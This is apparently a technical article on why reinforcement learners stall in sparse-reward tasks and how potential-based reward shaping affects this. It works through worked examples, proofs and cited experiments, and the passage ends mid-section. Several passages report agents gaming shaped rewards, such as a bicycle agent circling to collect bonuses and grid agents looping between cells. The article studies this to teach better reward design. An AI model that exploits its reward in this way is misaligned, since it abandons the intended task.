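# Reward shaping, demonstrations and human guidance as remedies for local optima in reinforcement learning

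## Sparse rewards and local optima in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs, driving software and language models.

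The agent learns only from what it tries. If rewards are very rare, it may never receive one and so have nothing to learn from. If a mediocre behaviour earns a small reward, the agent can settle on it and never discover a far better one. People can help by adding rewards for intermediate steps, recording examples of the task done well, or scoring and correcting the agent while it trains. All three methods take human effort and can go wrong, so it helps to know why learning has stalled before choosing one.

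### How a reinforcement learner works

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a car, its position and speed), picks an *action* and receives a numerical *reward*. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so finishing sooner gives a slightly higher return. A *sparse* reward is zero for almost every state and action, typically because the agent is rewarded only for completing the task.

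The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A *value function* estimates the expected return. V(s) is the estimate from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the estimate if the agent first takes action a in state s. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. V, Q and A all assume that the agent follows its present policy afterwards, which causes much of the difficulty described below.

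*Policy gradient* methods treat the expected return as a landscape over the policy's parameters and take small steps uphill. The simplest case is a table with one adjustable score θ(s,a) for every action in every state, which a function called the softmax turns into probabilities. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope for that case:

∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

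Here d(s) is the (discounted) share of time the agent spends in state s. So a score changes quickly only if the agent visits the state, tries the action there, and finds it better or worse than usual.

The agent has to estimate this slope from episodes it has run, and the estimates are noisy. Many systems therefore use *actor-critic* learning. They train a second network, the *critic*, to predict values, and they adjust the policy, the *actor*, towards actions with high predicted values.

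Learners also differ in whose experience they can use. An *on-policy* method such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains only on transitions that its current policy has just produced. An *off-policy* method such as DQN or SAC can train on actions that another policy chose, which matters here mainly because that other policy can be a person. It also stores old transitions in a *replay buffer* for reuse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of the same data.

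### The corridor

Picture a corridor with a goal 20 steps to the right. At each step the agent either goes right or turns left. Twenty moves to the right earn a reward of 1. A left turn at the first step ends the episode with a consolation prize of 0.1, and a left turn at any later step ends it with nothing. Leave out discounting (γ = 1), and let the policy have a single parameter, the probability p of going right, which is the same at every step. The expected return is then

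J(p) = 0.1(1 − p) + p²⁰

The first term is the consolation prize times the chance of turning left at once. The second is the chance of moving right 20 times in a row. The best policy is p = 1, which gives a return of 1.

An untrained agent starts near p = 0.5. It reaches the goal with probability 0.5²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes. The slope of the return is

J′(p) = −0.1 + 20p¹⁹

and at p = 0.5 the second term comes to 0.00004, which leaves a slope of about −0.1. Uphill is to the left. The slope turns positive only where p¹⁹ exceeds 0.005, which means p above roughly 0.757.

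| p | Chance of reaching the goal | J(p) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.100 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.050 | −0.10 |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 1,250 | 0.031 | −0.08 |
| 0.757 | about 1 in 260 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 8 | 0.132 | +2.6 |
| 1 | certain | 1.000 | +19.9 |

If each update moves p by a tenth of the slope, the agent is at p = 0.4 after ten updates and would reach the goal about once in 91 million episodes. After fifty updates, it turns left every time and collects 0.1 forever. This calculation uses the exact slope, so noise isn't the cause. More episodes per update would only make the agent's estimate of the slope more accurate, and following the slope leads it away from the goal.

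An agent's current return is also a poor predictor of how well it will do after further training. A policy with p = 0.8 has a return of about 0.032, less than the random agent's 0.05, but gradient ascent from there reaches the goal. The random agent is on the other side of a minimum in the return, so gradient ascent moves it away from the goal.

### Three failures that go by one name

Practitioners often say a learner is stuck in a "local optimum" whenever its return has stopped rising. The slope formula has three factors, and a problem with each one causes a different kind of stall.

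A **plateau** appears when the agent almost never visits the states that matter, so d(s) is close to zero there. Without the consolation prize, the return in the corridor is p²⁰, which has no local optimum to trap the agent. Its slope at p = 0.5 is positive, but only 0.00004. An agent that estimates this slope from 1,000 episodes has about one chance in a thousand of reaching the goal even once, and if it never does, its estimate is exactly zero.

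Agarwal and colleagues prove that the return can be almost flat even where the policy is far from optimal. Their example is a chain with H + 2 states, four actions, and a reward only at the far end. If the policy takes the correct action with probability below 1/4 in every state, and H is large enough, the slope is at most (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 1,000, that is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, while the policy falls short of the best return by at least 125. Several higher derivatives are just as small, so there is almost no curvature for methods that use it to escape. Agarwal and colleagues also note that algorithms that explore systematically solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its size, so the weakness lies in policy gradients rather than in the task.

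Plateaus can also arise because an agent's policy determines its future training data, as Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Ray Interference*. When several skills share a network, the agent may learn them one after another, with a plateau before each. A critic does not guarantee progress either. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) found in *The problem with DDPG* that a standard off-policy actor-critic method can converge to a poor solution in a simple, deterministic task with sparse rewards.

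**A true local optimum** is a policy that every small change makes worse. The corridor with the consolation prize has one at p = 0, because the advantage of an action is calculated as if the agent keeps following its current policy afterwards. For a random agent, going right at the first step is worth about 0.000002, since 19 more coin flips must come out correctly. Turning left is worth 0.1, so it is the better choice for an agent that keeps moving at random.

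Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an even smaller example with two positions, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. The agent chooses "right" with the same probability in both positions. Always choosing right is best when the discount factor exceeds 1/2. But when an agent that rarely chooses right does move right, it incurs a cost of 2 and will probably move straight back, incurring another 2. A small increase in the probability of choosing right therefore raises its costs, so gradient steps lead it to always choose left.

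The continuous mountain car, a well-known test problem, contains the same trap. An underpowered car in a valley must rock backwards to gain enough momentum to climb the hill in front of it. In the version that *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019) describes, the car earns 100 at the top and loses the square of the force it applies on each earlier step. Standing still therefore scores zero, and pushing without reaching the top scores less. In experiments with a similar reward, *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020) reports that a baseline learner stayed stuck if it missed the goal in its first several episodes. Increasing the random variation in its actions did not help, nor did an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy random. In a few runs the baseline reached the top early by accident and went on to score over 90.

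A policy that has stopped exploring gives the better action a probability π(a|s) close to zero. That action still has a positive advantage, so the gradient points the right way, but the update is tiny. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with one state and three actions that pay 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The example has no local optimum, because shifting probability to the best action always raises the average reward. The policy starts with probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Its average reward is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best 0.751. Each action's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its probability, so the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. The policy moves towards the action that pays 0.9, and ordinary gradient ascent needs over 7,000 updates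 to move away from that action, even with exact gradients.

Very bad actions make it harder for a policy to escape a local optimum. As long as the policy occasionally takes them, its average reward stays below the reward for its most probable action, so that action keeps a positive advantage and becomes even more probable. Mei and Osband propose weighting each term of the update by a function of its advantage times its surprise, which reduces the influence of rare bad actions. This greatly shortens the escape when every state has its own parameters. They also construct a case with shared parameters where their method stalls at a poor policy, though in an image-classification test with a shared network it still recovered faster than the ordinary update.

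A learner can even lose a good action that it began with. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this for language models in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, where the policy is the model and the action is a whole response. They construct a problem in which the initial model produces the best response at least one time in six. Exact gradient ascent raises the average reward at every step while the probability of the best response falls almost to zero. A long plateau follows, and the number of updates needed to get within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε. A penalty for straying from the initial model does not prevent this collapse, because the penalty has to be weak to permit real improvement, and a weak penalty counteracts the collapse only after it has happened. For the algorithms they analyse, periodically moving the penalty's reference point to the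 latest policy does preserve the good response.

All these stalls look the same on a learning curve. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) offer a way to tell some of them apart. They move the policy's parameters a little in a random direction, then equally far in the opposite direction, and measure the return each time. If both moves lower the return in every direction tried, the policy is probably at a local optimum. If one move raises the return about as much as the other lowers it, the policy is on a slope. If neither changes the return much, the region is flat. They acknowledge that in a network with many parameters, a random sample of directions can easily miss the one that helps.

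They applied the test to a 5 × 5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another. Exact gradient ascent ended at the lesser reward from about 25% of random starting policies. Around that solution they found both a negligible slope and slight downward curvature, so a local optimum and a flat region can coincide. When they added an entropy bonus that faded during training, no runs ended at the lesser reward. A similar bonus did nothing in the mountain car task. Together, these results suggest that randomness helps when a random walk can reach a better reward, but does little when reaching it takes a long, coordinated sequence of actions.

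### What the convergence proofs guarantee

For years, the standard guarantee for policy gradients was only that they converge to a point where the slope is zero. Agarwal and colleagues proved a much stronger result for the table-of-scores policy described above. If the agent follows exact gradients with small enough steps, and every state has a positive probability of starting an episode, the value of every state converges to the best achievable value, so the agent does not get trapped in bad local optima.

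This seems to contradict the corridor example, but the condition on start states explains most of the difference. The agent visits every state at least as often as episodes begin there, so under this condition d(s) cannot shrink to zero anywhere. The slope can then vanish while a better action exists only if the probability of that action shrinks to zero. The hard part of the proof is showing that gradient ascent does not end that way. With that case ruled out, no action in any state has a positive advantage at the end, so the policy is optimal.

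The corridor shows how much the condition does. Let episodes begin with equal probability at each of the 20 positions, and leave the consolation prize at the first. From one step away, the agent reaches the goal with probability p, from two steps away with probability p², and so on, so that the average return becomes

(1/20) · [0.1(1 − p) + p + p² + … + p²⁰]

Its slope is at least 0.045 for every p from 0 to 1, so the valley is gone. Even an agent that always turns left would start to learn from the episodes that begin next to the goal. Giving each step its own probability without changing the start helps far less. For a random agent, the slope is still about −0.1 at the first step and about two millionths at each later step. Agarwal and colleagues left open whether gradient ascent always reaches the optimum when some states are never starting points.

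The guarantee also sets no limit on how long convergence takes. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a task with at most three actions per state in which the agent starts from every state equally often, begins with a uniformly random policy and follows exact gradients. The agent still needs on the order of |S|^(2^(c/(1−γ))) updates, where |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor and c is a constant. The states form a chain in which the policy at one state cannot improve until the policy at earlier-learned states has, and the delays compound.

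Other update rules have better convergence guarantees. Agarwal and colleagues prove a polynomial bound on the number of updates when a penalty on small probabilities is added. The bound grows with the square of the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, which is the largest ratio, over all states, between the time an optimal policy spends in a state and the probability of starting there. In a corridor where every episode starts at the left end, this coefficient is infinite. The *natural policy gradient* avoids this dependence by rescaling the update so that d(s) and π(a|s) cancel and only the advantage remains. With exact advantages, it gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates.

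Exact advantages are hard to obtain, though. In the corridor, they would require an accurate value for a position that the random agent sees once in half a million episodes. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that when the agent has to sample, the faster natural gradient can settle on an inferior action, because the probability of drawing the best action falls too fast for the agent to correct itself. The slower softmax gradient shifts probability toward one action less sharply, and *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) finds that it reaches the best action almost surely in this one-state setting.

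Most practical policies are neural networks, where changing the behaviour in one state changes it in others, so the tabular result does not apply. Bhandari and Russo identify a condition that would rule out bad stationary points, which is that improving any policy in the class state by state must give another policy in the class. The one-parameter corridor does not meet this condition, because the state-by-state improvement from p = 0.5 is to go left at the first step and right at all the others, and no single p can express that. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) proves exponentially fast convergence for tasks with continuous states and actions, but only for the return plus an entropy-type bonus, and it assumes that the policy's features can represent the relevant values. These results do not guarantee that a robot or a driving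 agent with a sparse reward and a fixed starting point will find its goal.

### Three remedies

Starting episodes from many different points in the task is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical machine, so practitioners usually bring in human knowledge in other ways. *Reward shaping* adds extra rewards for progress, such as a small reward for each step to the right. Its potential-based form adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is, and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. *Learning from demonstrations* gives the agent recordings of an expert doing the task, which it can copy, keep in its replay buffer or use as a source of starting states. In *human guidance during training*, a person watches the agent learn and either scores its behaviour or takes over the controls when it goes wrong.

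## Potential-based shaping and what its guarantee covers

A bonus for progress can help an agent that cannot find a distant reward, but the agent may pursue the bonus instead. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near its starting point, and received the bonus on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

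Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. Every move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that finishes. Subtracting 3 from the reward for every move back fixes this, because a round trip then earns −2, as it did originally.

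### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into the general rule of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), and for a move from s to s′ the agent receives, on top of the task reward,

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the bonus for each step equals the change in the potential Φ, so it is negative when the potential falls. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any Φ, including one that ranks the states badly.

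The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. Over three moves, with the usual discounting, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last survive. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Over N moves the result is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

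The agent's actions don't affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state it starts in. In a task that never ends, the other term goes to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. So the bonus lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and doesn't change how the policies rank.

The sum can begin at any state. For any fixed policy, the values with the bonus (marked with a prime) are therefore

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

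All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the best one remains the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

It also follows from these formulas that the ideal Φ(s) is the return an optimal policy would get from s. With this potential, the optimal values with the bonus are zero everywhere. The expected immediate reward is zero for the best action in each state and lower for any other action, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew this Φ would already have solved the task, but an approximation can still help. In one of the grid experiments that Klassen describes, each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and gives a reward of −1, so the designers set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

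Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other form of added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer assumes something about the task. Parr's university lecture *Shaping* (2024) gives the intuition for γ = 1. A bonus that preserves the optimal policy in every task must sum to zero around every loop of states. If some loop adds up to a positive bonus, there is a task in which the agent gets more reward by repeating the loop than by finishing. Any bonus that sums to zero around every loop is a difference of potentials.

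*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the converse by showing that potentials remain the only safe additive form even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about how the environment behaves. Bahrpeyma (2026) stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the result concerns bonuses that must be safe under *all* dynamics. In a particular task, another bonus may do no harm. For example, an agent in the corridor cannot walk back, so it cannot collect a plain bonus for the same step to the right more than once.

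### Why terminal states need zero potential

Most practical tasks end, and then the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) matters because the agent's actions determine where the episode stops. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for taking the first exit and 1,000γ for taking the second. It therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

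Grześ's remedy sets the potential to zero at any state where an episode stops. The shaping reward on the last move then cancels all the potential the agent has built up. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

Time limits complicate the rule. Grześ counts the state reached at the time limit as terminal. Some training software instead treats a time limit as an interruption and uses the critic to estimate the return that would have followed, so the potential at that point keeps its usual value. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is then about 4% of the final potential, which is small enough to ignore in many tasks.

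### The corridor keeps its trap

Potential-based shaping preserves bad local optima as well as the best policy. If every policy's return shifts by the same constant, the differences in return between policies stay the same. The slope given by the formula in the previous section is also unchanged, because the bonus lowers Q and V by the same Φ(s) and so leaves the advantage Q − V as it was. The other two factors, the time a given policy spends in a state and the probability of the action, do not depend on rewards.

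In the earlier corridor example, the goal is 20 steps to the right, turning left at once earns 0.1, and γ = 1. Suppose the potential rises by 0.05 per cell, from 0 at the start to 0.95 in the last cell before the goal, and is zero wherever an episode ends. Each step to the right now gives an immediate reward of 0.05. An agent that turns left in cell 7 has collected 0.35 by then and loses 0.35 on the turn. An agent that reaches the goal receives the reward of 1 and loses 0.95, so its last step also nets 0.05, and its 20 rewards add up to 1.

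| How the episode goes | Bonuses on the way | Bonus on the last move | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Left in cell 7 | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Right all the way | +0.95 | −0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Shaping does not change the totals, so the expected return and its slope stay the same for every p. Exact gradient ascent from p = 0.5 still ends with the agent turning left every time.

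If the designer forgot the terminal rule and let the agent keep its bonuses, the slope at p = 0.5 would be about +0.1, and gradient ascent would move the policy toward the goal. Cancelling the bonuses makes shaping safe, but in this task it also preserves the local optimum.

The bonus also gives no hint to an agent that estimates the slope by adding up the rewards that followed each action once the episode has ended. From cell 7, every way of failing lowers its return by 0.35, whether it turns left straight away or ten cells later. For such an agent the potential serves only as a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise. According to *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on automating chip design, a potential that correlates with the original return reduces the variance of the gradient estimate and speeds up learning, but an unrelated one adds variance.

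### What shaping can still change

Potential-based shaping nevertheless speeds up many learners, because few of them follow the exact gradient of the return. They start from arbitrary value estimates, give most credit to rewards that arrive soon, and learn only about the states they visit, all of which shaping can affect.

**Initial values.** Q-learning is an off-policy method that keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every action and, after each move, shifts it towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the bonus. The other does not, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the first learner's error after a move is

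r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a)

and this is also the second learner's error, because its estimates already contain the two potentials. Both tables therefore change by the same amounts throughout training. If the learner chooses actions by comparing estimates within a state, as the common rules do, the two behave identically. Wiewiora concludes that with a finite table of states one might as well set the initial estimates and leave the rewards alone.

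In the corridor, an unshaped Q-learner that starts with all estimates at zero learns that turning left gives a reward of 0.1, but it has no evidence for going right until it happens to reach the goal. With shaping, and estimates that move fully to each new target, the first exploratory step to the right raises the estimate for "right" to 0.05. The second raises it to 0.10 and the third to 0.15, provided that the agent keeps going right for two more cells each time. The estimate for "right" exceeds the 0.1 reward for turning left after three attempts, whereas a random search for the goal would need hundreds of thousands.

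The equivalence also explains how shaping can hurt. Wiewiora points out that when initial estimates are below their true values, a learner can take exponential time to reach a goal for the first time. Optimistic initial estimates reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks, where updating one state changes the estimates for others.

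**Short-horizon credit.** An actor-critic learner scores an action by the rewards of the next few steps plus the critic's estimate of everything later. In the extreme case, a corridor agent's critic still outputs zero everywhere, so the agent credits each action only with its immediate reward. At the start, turning left (0.1) looks better than going right (0.05). In every later cell, going right looks better because turning left subtracts the potential gained so far. Weighting each cell by how often a random agent reaches it gives an apparent slope of about +0.1 at p = 0.5, whereas the true slope is −0.1. The agent therefore moves towards the goal because its gradient estimate has the wrong sign.

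This help is temporary. As the critic improves, its estimates approach V(s) − Φ(s), the potentials cancel, and the agent follows the true slope again. It escapes the local optimum only if p has passed 0.757, the bottom of the valley, by then. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) gives a formal account of such speed-ups based on a "reward horizon", which concentrates exploration on a critical region of the task.

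*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves how much exploration a designer's knowledge can save. It starts from UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, so that the agent searches everywhere until it has reason to stop. The designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return achievable from each state. The estimate may be wrong, as long as the true value never exceeds βṼ(s) for some factor β ≥ 1.

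The learner uses Ṽ in two ways. It scales its exploration bonus, which after N tries of an action is roughly Ṽ/√N, so that unpromising states attract fewer visits. It also caps its own value estimates at βṼ(s), which lets it abandon a region as soon as the cap falls below what it can earn elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total return lost over T episodes compared with an optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, it is at most

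B · log(T/δ) + (regret of UCBVI on the remaining states)

B depends on the task and on the quality of Ṽ but not on T. The remaining states are those that Ṽ does not rule out. The second term grows with √T, much faster than the first, so most of the saving comes from ruling states out. If the agent starts in the middle of a maze and the goal lies to one side, a good Ṽ removes the other half of the maze from the search.

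This is one of the few proofs that shaping reduces the experience an agent needs, but it covers only a specific algorithm. That algorithm does not add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and it relies on an exploration bonus and a cap that a standard PPO agent lacks. Potential-based rewards in general are not guaranteed to reduce the experience needed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount or steer exploration away from the useful states, even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

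When several agents learn in one environment, this effect on exploration can change the final outcome. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) explain in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone) but can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Shifting and updating the potential

Adding a constant to every potential does not change which states the designer prefers, but it can determine whether an agent learns at all. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the initial action-value estimates. If all of them equal Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. When a good action's shaped reward is below this threshold, trying it initially lowers its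 estimate, so the action looks like a mistake.

They showed the effect in a 25 × 25 grid, using the value of the optimal policy as the ideal potential. The best actions then earn exactly zero and all others earn less. When the initial estimates were 1 or −1, Q-learning failed to converge within 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, the agent had to try every action, possibly many times, before its estimates fell far enough for it to tell them apart. With estimates of −1, whatever poor action it tried first looked like an improvement. With initial estimates of zero the agent converged quickly, and with 0.01 its performance was also stable.

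Changing the initial estimates is awkward in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential instead. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to the reward of every step except the last. They choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the ordinary reward per step, so that a step with no change in potential is exactly at the threshold. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they tried three values of Q₀ and several shifts, and only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

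The shift causes a problem at the last step of an episode, because terminal potentials have to stay at zero. If every step carries a penalty of 1, γ is 0.95 and the estimates start at zero, the recommended shift is −20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode anywhere. Some runs in the grid got stuck returning to a square where the time limit had once ended an episode. This problem did not appear in the mountain car task, where a DQN agent used the car's speed as the potential. The shift that cancelled the penalty for each step gave the best policies there.

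Designers may also want to revise Φ while the agent trains, for instance when they estimate it from the agent's own experience. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and in s′. The potential added when the agent arrives in a state therefore equals the one subtracted when it leaves, and the sum telescopes as before. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with random potentials that kept changing. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because an initial estimate cannot account for later changes to the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this theorem to let a vision-language model improve its potentials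 throughout training.

A replay buffer can prevent the potential terms from cancelling. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of recomputing the bonus for a stored transition. If the software keeps the old potential for s but uses a new one for s′, the terms no longer match and the proof fails. If it uses the current potential for both, the bonus is valid at that moment, but the critic's target changes every time the potential changes.

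### Shortest paths, straight lines and lava

Opinions differ on how often designers use the exact potential-based formula. Parr told his students that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, but Gupta and colleagues write that practitioners rarely use the formula and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may be biased. In navigation, most of the evidence that a distance measure should account for walls comes from studies of rewards that aren't potential-based, so it was unclear how much the choice of distance measure matters when the bonus is potential-based.

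Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with 160 training runs. They pre-registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests before each experiment. A PPO agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid between opposite corners within 324 steps. The way is blocked by a wall with one opening in the SimpleCrossing task, and by a line of lava with one opening in LavaCrossing. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The reward for reaching the goal is between 0.1 and 1, and is higher for faster routes. The map changes every episode, and the agent has no memory and observes only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of its surroundings.

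They changed only the reward. One potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal and another was minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles, both scaled to equal −1 at the start. They also trained agents without shaping, and agents with a "naive" bonus that rewarded reducing the straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize increasing it. They scored each run by its success rate averaged over the whole of training, from 0 (never succeeds) to 1 (always succeeds). Each entry below is the mean score of ten runs, followed by the number of runs that never learned the task.

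| Reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight line | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Straight line, lower near lava | 0.47 (1) | – | – | – |
| Shortest path | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
| Shortest path, shifted by +1 | – | – | – | 0.61 (2) |
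| Naive bonus | 0.00 (10) | – | 0.00 (10) | – |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly beat the straight-line potential with both views. It also beat no shaping, though only barely with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons). The straight-line potential had no detectable benefit in any condition, and in the wall task with the small view it was significantly worse than no shaping.

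The unshaped agent's failures help explain this. Within about 100,000 steps, it had mostly stopped dying in the lava. Its remaining failures were mostly timeouts, and in 88% of those it had never crossed the line, so it mainly struggled to find the opening. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, whereas a straight line often points at the lava. In the wall task with the larger view, the unshaped agent eventually succeeded almost every time, so shaping had little to improve.

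This is good evidence that a potential can fix an exploration problem, but computing the shortest path required a complete map, which the agent never saw. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test whether giving that information directly to the critic would have worked as well.

Shaping made the agents enter the lava more often early in training. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of training episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%, respectively.

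Potential-based shaping sets the potential of terminal states to zero. In the lava task every non-terminal state had a negative potential, so moving into any terminal state gives a bonus. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent that gives most weight to immediate rewards takes a while to learn this. In a simulator the delay only wastes episodes, but on a physical robot each of those episodes could end in a crash. Lowering the potential of cells next to the lava did not improve learning, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in death.

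None of the 20 runs with the naive bonus learned either task. The bonus has the same flaw as the bicycle reward. An agent can collect a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as it gets for reaching the goal, by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells, which takes six actions including the turns. The trained agents looped in nearly every episode. Episodes that ran out of time had accumulated 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 under the straight-line potential. Both rewards contain the same information about distance and differ only in that the potential-based one penalises moving away from the goal.

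**Unexplained loops.** Three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential also failed in the wall task with the small view. They went round in loops and never learned, although every unshaped run learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar first suspected a side effect of discounting. When the potential is negative, an agent that stands still receives (γ − 1)Φ(s) at each step, a small positive reward that grows with distance from the goal. The discounted total is still correct, but the undiscounted rewards add up over a long episode. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected a total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal collected only 2.11 to 2.14.

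To test this, they added 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of ten runs still never learned. The loops did not become less frequent, and the average score was 0.32 below that of unshaped agents. The shift also reduces the reward for the final step into the goal by nearly 1, and after 500,000 steps half of the runs still succeeded in under 5% of training episodes.

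The reward for standing still is therefore not the whole explanation. One possibility is that the critic cannot learn V(s) − Φ(s) from a 5 × 5 window, because Φ depends on the agent's position on the full map. Another is the training software's automatic rescaling of rewards, which changes the size of the bonus. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither. They treat the loop experiments as exploratory because they used only ten runs per condition, two small tasks and a single PPO configuration. They also found no sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

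## How shaped rewards remove some local optima and create others

Potential-based shaping leaves the corridor's trap in place because the agent gives back its bonuses when an episode ends. Suppose that the agent keeps them. Every step to the right now earns 0.05, whatever happens later. The rest is as before, with a goal worth 1 after 20 steps and a prize of 0.1 for turning left at once. The agent takes its k-th step to the right with probability pᵏ, so the expected return becomes

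J(p) = 0.1(1 − p) + p²⁰ + 0.05(p + p² + … + p²⁰)
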